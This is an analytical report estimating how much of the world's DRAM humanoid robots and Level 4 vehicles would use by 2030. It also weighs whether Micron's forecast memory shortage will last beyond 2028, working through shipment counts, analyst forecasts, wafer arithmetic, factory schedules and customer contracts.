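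Part of the difference probably comes from definitions. IDC includes robots that are only partly human in shape, and Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, a Chinese company that makes two-armed robots on wheels.

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's count.

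| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | – | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only |

Whichever count is right, sales are growing fast. Counterpoint's latest count is over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total would be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

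Most of these robots do work that needs little memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data. About 19% greeted or served customers, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Small robots such as Unitree's G1 sell best for shows and research. Counterpoint expects growth over the next five years to come mainly from service and industrial robots, which are more likely to need large models on board.

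The number of robots in use is easy to confuse with annual sales. Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations for 2025 and projected that the cumulative total would pass 100,000 by 2027, but that total adds up several years of sales. A robot sold in 2026 adds to DRAM demand that year and not again until its owner replaces it, because its memory is soldered in.

### Forecasts for 2030

One of the clearest forecasts, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026), predicts that worldwide shipments will grow nearly 95% a year and exceed 510,000 by 2030. Growth at that rate from IDC's 18,000 in 2025 gives about 508,000 in 2030, so the forecast is for sales in 2030 alone.

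TechSpot gives a worldwide range of 250,000 to 1.2 million a year without naming the forecasters. The top of the range matches the Morgan Stanley figure that MPAK used, and the bottom matches a Goldman Sachs forecast from early 2024, before sales rose sharply.

| Forecaster | Published | Humanoids sold per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omdia | July 2024 | 38,000 in 2030 |
| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 in 2030 |
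| Range given by TechSpot | October 2026 | 250,000 to 1.2 million by 2030 |
| Omdia | January 2026 | Nearly 2.6 million by 2035 |

The oldest forecast in the table has already proved too low. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 sales in 2030, but by Counterpoint's count the industry reached that level in the first nine months of 2026. By Omdia's own count, sales passed 10,000 two years earlier than it had predicted. Omdia now expects nearly 2.6 million sales a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026).

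This counts in Micron's favour, because today's forecasts may also turn out too low. But a forecast of 510,000 is harder to beat than one of 38,000. A few Chinese companies selling robots for shows and laboratories were enough to beat the smaller forecast, while beating the larger one will require hundreds of thousands of buyers a year who have useful work for a humanoid.

### Counterpoint's forecast of robot memory

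Of these firms, only Counterpoint is known to have published a forecast of the DRAM itself. 권 (2026) reports in *“4년 뒤 20배 폭증”…삼전닉스 '로봇 D램' 메모리 새 성장동력 떴다* that Counterpoint expects humanoids' total DRAM demand to grow from 8,300 terabits in 2026 to about 172,000 in 2030.

A terabit is a thousand gigabits, or 125GB, so the totals are about 1.04 million gigabytes in 2026 and 21.5 million in 2030. Dividing each by Counterpoint's average memory per robot for that year gives the number of robots:

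- 2026: 1.04 million GB ÷ 19GB = about 55,000 robots
- 2030: 21.5 million GB ÷ 39GB = about 550,000 robots

The result for 2026 is very close to the 54,000 robots that current sales suggest, and the result for 2030 is close to IDC's forecast. Most of the twentyfold growth therefore comes from a tenfold rise in sales, while memory per robot only doubles. If every robot had 200GB, the same 21.5 million gigabytes would be enough for only about 107,000 of them.

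The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026) cites Counterpoint's forecast alongside Mehrotra's 200GB and says the memory industry "shares a similar outlook". Counterpoint's figure is 39GB per robot, about a fifth of Mehrotra's. Both can be right because 권 describes the 39GB as a "blended" figure, an average over all kinds of humanoid. If one robot in eight had 200GB and the others had 16GB, the average would be 39GB. About 69,000 of the 550,000 robots sold in 2030 would then match Mehrotra's description.

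### Driverless cars

Level 4 cars are harder to count than humanoids because analysts usually forecast how many robotaxis will be in service. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025, and its Chinese rivals had roughly a thousand each. In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States and about 500,000 in China by 2030.

If those fleets doubled during 2030, operators would buy about 270,000 cars that year, or 300,000 vehicles with some allowance for other countries and driverless trucks. At 200GB each, those vehicles would need 60 million gigabytes of DRAM, about three times what Counterpoint expects for humanoids. On these numbers Mehrotra was right to put cars first, although 1.2 million humanoids with 200GB each would need four times as much DRAM as the vehicles.

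Private owners could add far more. People buy roughly 90 million new cars and light commercial vehicles a year, so if 1% of those sold in 2030 were Level 4, that would be 900,000 vehicles. Carmakers do not yet sell Level 4 cars to the public on any scale, and a car that costs much more than an ordinary one would take time to reach even 1% of sales.

The number of driverless cars could jump without Micron selling any more memory. Tesla believes 32GB is enough for unsupervised driving. If it is right and regulators agree, a software update could turn millions of its existing cars into Level 4 vehicles.

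Ordinary cars already use more DRAM than robots or robotaxis are likely to use in 2030. At Mehrotra's figure of 16GB for the average car, 90 million new cars a year need 1.44 billion gigabytes. If carmakers doubled the average to 32GB by 2030, they would need another 1.44 billion gigabytes a year, six times as much as 1.2 million robots with 200GB each. Most of those cars would still have human drivers, so driver assistance could add more to Micron's sales this decade than driverless cars and humanoids combined, though Mehrotra's remarks on physical AI were about machines that act on their own.

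Other robots are unlikely to change the estimate much. Avnet, a distributor of Micron's parts, lists 8GB to 64GB for the autonomous carts that move goods around warehouses. A million carts a year with 64GB each would need 64 million gigabytes, about as much as the robotaxis.

### How much DRAM the industry makes

The figure of 45 billion gigabytes for the world's yearly DRAM output comes from a weak source, the X post by DirtyTesLa that IT之家 reported, but two rough checks suggest it is about right.

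One way to check the figure of 45 billion gigabytes is to count wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* says that in October 2025 OpenAI reportedly planned to use up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or up to 40% of the world's supply. That implies a world supply of about 2.25 million wafers a month, or 27 million a year. To make 45 billion gigabytes from that many wafers, manufacturers would have to get about 1,670GB from each one, or about 830 working 16Gb chips.

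A standard 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, or about 85 square millimetres for each working chip. Recent 16Gb chips are somewhat smaller, often between 50 and 70 square millimetres. The difference is a reasonable allowance for defects, waste at the edges, older designs and HBM, which takes up more wafer area.

Phones provide another check. The average smartphone had 8.4GB of DRAM at the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *Global Average Smartphone Memory Hits 8.4GB by December 2025* (2026). At about 1.2 billion phones a year, that is 10 billion gigabytes, or 22% of the 45 billion, which is believable for a market that now mainly serves data centers. Neither check would reveal an error of 20% or 30%, but an error that size would matter little because the robots' share is a fraction of 1%.

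Output in 2030 is less certain because it depends on factories still under construction or only planned. Early estimates for 2026 were optimistic. PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'* quotes a Counterpoint analyst's forecast that DRAM output from five manufacturers would grow 26% in 2026. But Counterpoint's third-quarter figures show shipments only about 4% higher than a year earlier. Manufacturers may have sold more from stock in 2025, which would make shipments grow more slowly than output in 2026.

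Taking 45 billion gigabytes as the output for 2026, these rates give a wide range for 2030:

| Growth per year | Output in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 53 billion GB |
| 15% | 79 billion GB |
| 26% | 113 billion GB |

The middle rate is a plausible assumption. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2025) projects that DRAM's share of the wafers chipmakers use will rise from 16% to nearly 21% by 2030. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, DRAM makers would have about 30% more wafers. They would then need to fit a third more memory on each one to reach 79 billion gigabytes, or less than that if the total number of wafers also grew.

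### The share of supply

The table below uses the middle estimate of 79 billion gigabytes for 2030 and shows the share of today's output for comparison.

| Machines sold in 2030 | DRAM each | Total DRAM | Share of today's output | Share of 2030 output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 550,000 humanoids (Counterpoint) | 39GB | 0.02 billion GB | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 510,000 humanoids (IDC) | 200GB | 0.10 billion GB | 0.23% | 0.13% |
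| 1.2 million humanoids (highest forecast) | 200GB | 0.24 billion GB | 0.53% | 0.30% |
| 300,000 Level 4 vehicles | 200GB | 0.06 billion GB | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 1.2 million humanoids and 1 million Level 4 vehicles | 300GB | 0.66 billion GB | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The last row combines the highest forecast for robot sales with more than three times the estimated sales of Level 4 vehicles, at 300GB per machine, the figure Micron mentioned in March. The total is still less than 1% of 2030 DRAM output, and would exceed 1% only if output grew very slowly.

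Mehrotra did not define "important", so any threshold is a judgment, but 5% of supply seems modest. At today's output, 5% would equip about 11 million machines a year with 200GB each. At the middle estimate for 2030, it would equip almost 20 million, or more than one for every five new cars.

The 240 million gigabytes of DRAM in 1.2 million humanoids would be enough for about 29 million phones. Making it would take about 12,000 wafers a month at today's average yield, or about 1.3% of the number OpenAI alone reportedly planned to use.

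A memory maker might reasonably care more about growth than total sales. If output rises from 45 billion to 79 billion gigabytes, customers will buy 34 billion more in 2030 than they do now. The 1.2 million humanoids and 300,000 Level 4 vehicles would account for about 0.9% of that increase.

On these numbers, robots would be much too small a market in 2030 to protect memory makers from a downturn, though Lee Soo-rim, an analyst at DS Investment & Securities, told The Korea Daily that faster growth in humanoids could free the industry from its traditional cycles of boom and bust. If demand from all other customers fell by 5% of output, memory makers would have to sell memory for nearly 20 million extra robots to make up for it.

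### Which number matters most

Humanoids' share of the world's DRAM depends on how many robots companies sell, how much DRAM each robot has, and how much DRAM the industry makes. If companies sell 550,000 robots with 100GB each and the industry makes 79 billion gigabytes, the share is 0.07%. Changing one of these numbers at a time allows their effects to be compared.

| What changes | Range | Humanoids' share of DRAM |
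| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory per robot | 39GB to 300GB | 0.03% to 0.21% |
| Robots sold | 250,000 to 1.2 million | 0.03% to 0.15% |
| DRAM output | 113 billion to 53 billion GB | 0.05% to 0.10% |

Within these ranges, memory per robot makes the biggest difference. The robot memory market could be several times larger or smaller depending on who is right about Micron's disputed 200GB figure.

But more memory per robot can't by itself make humanoids important to the DRAM industry. If companies sell 550,000 a year, each robot would need more than 7,000GB for humanoids to take 5% of supply in 2030. Even with 300GB in each, companies would have to sell 13 million a year to reach that share. Sales have no comparable limit, and forecasts of them differ widely. IDC's forecast for 2030 is 13 times the one Omdia made less than two years earlier. Whether physical AI becomes an important driver of DRAM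 demand depends mainly on how quickly people buy the machines.

### What could make Micron right

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that humanoids and other autonomous machines are "largely absent" from current models of memory demand, and that demand late in the decade could exceed expectations if people adopt these machines as they adopted generative AI. But adding every humanoid and Level 4 vehicle in the forecasts above would raise expected demand by less than 1%, so the omission is serious only if sales grow much faster than forecast.

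Sales of humanoid robots have recently been tripling every year. If that continued from 50,000 in 2026, companies would sell about 4 million in 2030. With 200GB in each, these robots would take 1% of DRAM output. In 2032, companies would sell 36 million, which would take 7% of output if it kept growing by 15% a year.

Very few physical products keep tripling every year for six years, though. To build 36 million humanoids in 2032, manufacturers would need enough factories, motors and robot hands to make two robots for every five new cars. Tesla's planned line in Fremont would supply less than 3% of them, even at its full rate of about a million a year.

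Mehrotra may also have been thinking of revenue, which can rise much faster than the volume of memory sold. Kim (2026), in *Global Memory Market to Reach 1,500 Trillion This Year*, reports Counterpoint's forecast that memory revenue will quadruple in 2026, to 1,500 trillion won. Most of that increase comes from higher prices. At $20 per gigabyte, the DRAM in 1.2 million humanoids would bring in $4.8 billion a year.

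All the memory makers would share that revenue, which is less than half of what Micron now earns from data-center SSDs in a single quarter. At the autumn 2025 price of $4 per gigabyte, the robots' DRAM would sell for less than $1 billion.

A general rise in DRAM prices would not increase robots' share of revenue, because it would also raise the value of the memory in servers and phones. Their share would rise only if robot makers paid more per gigabyte than other customers. If they paid twice the average price, their 0.3% of volume would be about 0.6% of revenue. TechInsights expects the price gap between HBM and other DRAM to widen through the rest of the decade, which would shift revenue towards data centers.

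### After 2030

Micron's longer-term forecasts fit the sales estimates better. Gasgoo reports that Micron executives expect mass deployment of humanoids to begin during a five-year period around 2030. If that period runs into 2032 or 2033, robots could still be a small part of DRAM demand at the end of the decade and become important soon afterwards.

How soon humanoids would take 5% of the world's DRAM supply depends on how fast their sales grow. If sales kept growing at IDC's rate of 95% a year after 2030, and DRAM output grew 15% a year, humanoids with 200GB each would reach that share in 2037. Omdia forecasts much slower growth, to 2.6 million robots in 2035. Those robots would take about 0.3% of that year's output, the same share as 1.2 million would take in 2030, because DRAM output would double between those years.

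Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050 implies a far larger market. TechSpot reports it as 930 million humanoids, which is the number in use. If each lasted ten years, owners would need to buy about 93 million a year just to replace worn-out robots, roughly the number of cars sold annually now. At 200GB each, those replacements would need almost 19 billion gigabytes of DRAM a year, or about 41% of today's output.

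## Will the memory shortage last beyond 2028?

Micron forecasts that memory will be scarce through 2028, but it has given no date for the end of the shortage. In his prepared remarks on 30 September 2026, Mehrotra said memory and storage would be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026. He added that Micron had no "line of sight to when supply and demand will return to balance", even with the new factory space the industry is planning. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) quotes both statements.

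Claims that the shortage will last beyond 2028 rest on the second statement, which would be true whether the shortage ended in spring 2029 or in 2033. The first statement makes a very early end less likely, because a market much tighter in 2028 than in 2026 would have to change quickly to reach balance by January 2029, though memory markets have sometimes changed that quickly.

Reports differ on whether Mehrotra meant fiscal or calendar years. 鲍's news story puts the forecast in fiscal years, and the translated remarks below it use fiscal years in one place and calendar years in another. The English script uses "calendar", as did Mehrotra in a spoken comment quoted in Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, about four months before the calendar year. The difference matters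 because Micron expects two new DRAM factories to produce their first wafers in late 2028.

During 2026, forecasters pushed back the expected end of the shortage. Swain writes that earlier industry forecasts had supply and demand balancing in 2028. In June, Micron expected the shortage to last beyond 2027, according to Li (2026). Liang reported that by mid-September Micron's executives were warning that meaningful new supply might not start arriving until 2028.

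Micron has not gone further since then. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reports that Scott DeBoer, Micron's technology chief, said on 21 October that supply and demand might stay out of balance for the next two years. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that Kota Nosaka, the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said in late November that the market would probably tighten further in both years. It also cites a warning from the server maker HPE that shortages may last through the second half of 2028. HPE buys memory, so it has less reason than Micron to exaggerate the shortage, although a long one also helps it explain higher server prices.

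Mehrotra didn't define "balance". In a shortage, customers would buy more memory at today's prices if they could get it. The shortage can end because factories produce more, because customers want less, or because prices rise until enough buyers give up.

### Why output grows slowly

On a call with analysts in June, Murphy said supply is growing slowly because each new manufacturing process adds less memory per wafer than earlier ones did, HBM takes up more wafers, and any extra wafer capacity now requires new factories.

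Memory makers have traditionally raised output by shrinking the cells on a chip, so an existing factory gets more gigabytes from each wafer. Micron will start volume production with its next DRAM process in the second half of 2027, but each new process now brings smaller gains, so the company also needs more wafers.

HBM worsens the shortage because it needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Suppose a factory switches 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. At the industry average of roughly 1,670GB per wafer, it gives up 167,000GB of ordinary DRAM and gets about 56,000GB of HBM. The lost 111,000GB could have supplied about 550 robots with 200GB each. Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM through 2028.

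Higher profits don't currently explain this shift, because Micron's gross margin is lower on HBM than on ordinary DRAM. 鲍 reports that much higher HBM prices for 2027 will narrow the gap. Sadana told analysts in June that Micron wants its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market over time. A memory maker that abandoned such a goal could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM much sooner than it could build a factory. But Micron has already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM, so it is unlikely to do this on a large scale before 2028.

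Micron expects server shipments to grow by a high-teens percentage in both 2026 and 2027. To stretch the available memory, cloud companies and server makers have switched some servers from 96GB and 128GB modules to 32GB and 64GB ones, according to TrendForce research that Swain cites. This reduces their demand for now, but many would probably return to larger modules if prices fell, which would prolong the shortage.

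Micron expects the industry to ship around 25% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, measured by capacity. It forecasts annual growth in the low-to-mid 20% range for 2027 and 2028, according to a Tom's Hardware report that Slashdot quotes. At 22% to 25% a year, shipments would be 49% to 56% higher in 2028 than in 2026. Micron therefore expects demand to grow by more than half in two years. Its supply forecast is also well above the 15% annual growth assumed earlier to estimate the world's DRAM output in 2030, so robots would take an even smaller share of that output than estimated.

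Counterpoint found that third-quarter shipments rose only about 4%, so output may not be growing as fast as Micron says. If factories can't deliver the growth Micron expects, the shortage could last longer even if demand is weaker.

### When Micron's new factories open

Mehrotra gave investors this schedule, as translated by 鲍:

| Site | Product | First output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
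| Idaho, first factory | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| Singapore | NAND | Second half of 2028 |
| Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Late 2028 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | Late 2028 |
| New York, first factory | DRAM | 2030 |

The date for Tongluo is when Micron expects meaningful shipments. Micron bought that site with a factory building already standing, which saved years of construction. The first wafers from the other sites will add little to supply. Mehrotra said production from a new factory becomes more meaningful "starting a few quarters after initial output", because engineers have to install more machines and reduce the number of faulty chips.

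If "a few quarters" means about three, the first Idaho factory will start to add significant output in spring 2028, the second Idaho factory and Hiroshima in the second half of 2029, and New York in late 2030 or 2031. Micron could therefore be right about 2028 and the shortage could still ease in 2029, when several of its factories would be adding output.

The Hiroshima date looks tight. EconoTimes reports that Micron broke ground there in the summer of 2026 and plans to move equipment in during the second half of 2028. That leaves at most a few months before the first wafers are due, so a short delay would push them into 2029. Mehrotra also said the expansion is meant to support newer manufacturing processes, so some of its production may replace older output at the same site.

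Micron spent $19.6 billion on property, plant and equipment in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to its June results, and expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, which take the longest to finish. Once a building is ready, a company can wait to see how demand develops before installing machines. The buildings' opening dates therefore limit how soon Micron can expand, but they don't commit it to oversupplying the market in 2029.

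### What the customer agreements guarantee

By September Micron had signed 26 strategic customer agreements, up from 16 in June. It expects them to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, and some run to 2031. Micron puts the contracted sales it has yet to deliver (its "remaining performance obligations") at about $150 billion. Customers have committed $32 billion to secure their contracts, about a fifth of that amount.

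Customers are also committing earlier. They have reserved more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its negotiations are now about 2028.

These commitments are good evidence that large buyers expect to need a lot of memory for years. Companies can often cancel ordinary orders, but these contracts oblige them to pay. Micron risks little by publishing a forecast, whereas its customers could lose billions of dollars if they are wrong about demand.

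The contracts don't guarantee today's prices, though. About three quarters of the expected contract revenue comes under an agreed pricing framework, usually with a minimum and a maximum price. Micron and its customers will periodically negotiate the rest at market prices. So only about 26% of Micron's revenue through 2030 would have some agreed pricing, and the other 74% would fall if market prices did.

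The minimum prices may also be low. Micron expects revenue of $61.5 billion this quarter. Four years at that rate would bring in $984 billion, and 35% of that is $344 billion, more than twice the $150 billion in contracted sales. Either the $150 billion counts only guaranteed amounts, such as volumes at the minimum price, or Micron expects its revenue to fall. If it counts only guaranteed amounts, the contracts could still allow a large fall in prices.

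The 26 agreements aren't independent forecasts, because many of the customers are betting on the same growth in AI. All of them also signed during a severe shortage, when running out of memory probably worried them more than having too much. A cloud company might commit to more memory than it expects to need, partly as insurance.

If such a company later needed less memory, it would still have to pay Micron, but it could buy less from Samsung or SK Hynix, or sell the surplus. Market prices would then fall even if every customer honoured its contract. In June Micron said the agreements would make its own results more durable and predictable, which is a weaker claim than that they will keep the whole market short.

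### The case that this shortage ends like earlier ones

Memory has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. High prices encourage every manufacturer to expand at about the same time. The new factories open two or three years later, often after demand has slowed. Because most of a factory's costs are fixed, its owner usually keeps it running even at very low prices, which pushes prices down further. Micron's revenue halved in fiscal 2023, and the company lost $5.8 billion.

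In *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*, Cutress (2026) acknowledges the memory industry's history of "overcapacity and correction" but writes that the current market feels different because AI has made memory more valuable to its buyers. That may be a good reason to expect higher average prices than in the past, but manufacturers could still build too much, since more valuable memory gives them a stronger reason to build.

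In the quarter that ended in May 2026, Micron reported 4.5 times the revenue of a year earlier, while its cost of goods sold had risen by only 10%. At the previous year's gross margin of 38%, the same goods would have brought in about $10 billion instead of $41 billion. Prices could therefore fall by three quarters before Micron's margin returned to its level of mid-2025, when the company was still making a good profit.

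Micron's rivals have the same incentive to expand. In late 2025 Samsung restarted construction of its P5 factory at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, with production planned for 2028, and SK Hynix planned to open the first factory on its huge new site at Yongin in 2027. China's CXMT is now profitable enough to pay for much of its own expansion. American export controls limit CXMT's access to the most advanced equipment, but it could still supply ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and robots, which would free the other manufacturers to serve data centers.

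Mehrotra said Micron's forecast accounts for the industry's planned factory space. It can't include plans that rivals have kept secret or haven't yet made, and a company that expects a shortage until 2030 has good reason to plan more factories. Factories begun in 2027 would mostly affect supply from 2029 or 2030, so they cast more doubt on a very long shortage than on Micron's forecast for 2028.

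Customers may also be ordering more than they need. Nosaka said in November that they were receiving about half the DRAM they requested. A customer that needs 100,000 modules and expects to get half its order has a reason to ask for 200,000, or to place the same order with two suppliers. When supply improves, it cancels the extra orders, and apparent demand can fall quickly. The contracts with deposits are harder to inflate, but much of Micron's expected revenue comes from other sales.

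Falling sales of phones and PCs are a weaker argument. Micron expects unit sales in both markets to fall by double-digit percentages in 2026. Phones use about 10 billion gigabytes of DRAM a year, so a 10% drop in phone sales would free about 1 billion gigabytes, a tenth of what the industry would add in one year at Micron's forecast rate. Some buyers are also waiting for lower prices. IDC expects the average PC to cost 17% more in 2026, Swain reports, and people who have put off replacing an old laptop may buy one as soon as memory gets cheaper.

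A fall in AI spending could do far more damage. Micron's two data-center units brought in 61% of its revenue in the May quarter, and their customers have increased their orders fastest. TrendForce already expects growth in the big cloud companies' spending to slow from 98% in 2026 to 50% in 2027. That is still enormous growth, but the companies would need to keep spending much more each year for memory demand to outrun supply until the end of the decade.

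Late-2026 price forecasts fall between Micron's view and the case for a glut. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly each quarter, and Counterpoint expects them to settle around the middle of the year. Neither forecasts a collapse, but prices would normally rise faster if the market were about to become much tighter. Price limits in long-term contracts may explain part of the slowdown, and some buyers may have reached the most they can pay.

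Investors haven't settled the question either. Micron's shares fell 29% in July (Dina, 2026, *Micron is spending $10bn on a memory research lab*), yet at the end of September they were up more than 500% over 12 months (Wheatley, 2026, *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand*). In October, Vellante (2026) was still asking in *Micron's memory boom* whether the industry's cycles were ending.

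### How quickly the gap could close

When the shortage ends depends on how far demand will exceed supply at the end of 2028 and how fast demand will grow after that. Nobody knows either number. The table below assumes that supply keeps growing by 25% a year as the new factories open. One column starts with demand 10% above supply, an illustrative assumption. The other starts with demand at twice supply, which is a literal reading of Nosaka's remark.

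| Yearly change in demand after 2028 | Time to balance if demand starts 10% above supply | Time to balance if demand starts at twice supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 20% | 2.3 years | 17 years |
| Grows 15% | 1.1 years | 8.3 years |
| No growth | 5 months | 3.1 years |
| Falls 10% | 3 to 4 months | 2.1 years |

With a 10% gap, a fairly small change in growth moves the end of the shortage from early 2030 to spring 2031, and a pause in demand would end it by mid-2029. This uncertainty is a good reason for Micron to say that it can't see the end, and for readers not to take that statement as a prediction that the shortage will last well into the 2030s.

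The results in the last column look implausible for a market in which high prices are already driving away buyers of phones and PCs. If customers wanted twice as much DRAM at today's prices, manufacturers could probably charge much more. Much of the unmet half of demand is more likely to be duplicate orders, or memory that customers would like but could do without.

The shortage seems more likely than not to last into 2029 if AI spending keeps growing, because most of the new factories will have only just started production. The case for a shortage beyond 2030 is much weaker, because Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix will by then have had several years of exceptional profits to spend on new factories.

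### Where robots fit in

Robots have almost nothing to do with the shortage Micron forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Mehrotra attributed it mainly to AI in data centers and expects physical AI to matter later. TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'* correctly says that data centers will make the shortage worse through 2028 and that physical AI will follow. But it also says physical AI is "going to eat all your RAM by 2030", while forecasts of robot and driverless-car sales imply that these machines would use less than 1% of the world's DRAM.

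Mehrotra said Micron was expanding to meet demand at the end of the decade and beyond, and he named humanoid robots among the markets its American factories will supply. The second Idaho factory should reach useful volume in 2029 and New York a year or two later, about when he expects physical AI to matter. Investors who remember earlier gluts will want to know who will buy the memory if data center growth slows, and robots and driverless cars are part of Micron's answer.

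So far this part of Micron's business is small. The unit that sells memory for cars and embedded systems brought in $4.6 billion in the May quarter, or 11% of revenue, and most of that must have come from ordinary cars and industrial equipment. In the same quarter, Micron sent a robotaxi customer its first samples of a new DDR5 memory, the type of DRAM used in PCs and most servers.

TechSpot's headline goes much further, saying that robots will keep memory prices high "even if the AI bubble pops". At Micron's forecast growth rates, the industry would make at least 67 billion gigabytes of DRAM in 2028. If data centers were due to buy 61% of that, the same as their share of Micron's revenue, but cut their purchases by 20%, about 8 billion gigabytes would be left without a buyer. Robot makers would need to sell about 41 million extra robots with 200GB each to use it up, but the highest published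 forecast for 2030 is 1.2 million.

A collapse in AI spending would probably hurt robot sales too. Many humanoid companies rely on investors who are betting on AI, and they build on the same research and often the same chips as data-center AI. The effect would depend on the cause. If cloud companies bought fewer servers because AI models had become much cheaper to run, robot makers could benefit from the same improvement. If investors had lost confidence in AI, unprofitable start-ups would be among the first to run out of money.

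Cheaper memory would encourage more robot makers to include 200GB. Since these extra purchases would come after prices had fallen, they could slow a later decline but not prevent the first one.

If the memory market crashed, Micron's contracts would protect it far better than demand from robots would. The contracts cover $150 billion in sales, about thirty times what the DRAM for 1.2 million humanoids a year would be worth at late-2026 prices.

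Micron's predictions about the shortage and about robots are also in tension. Robot makers are most likely to put 200GB of DRAM in each machine if the new factories end the shortage, but Micron says it can't see an end to it.
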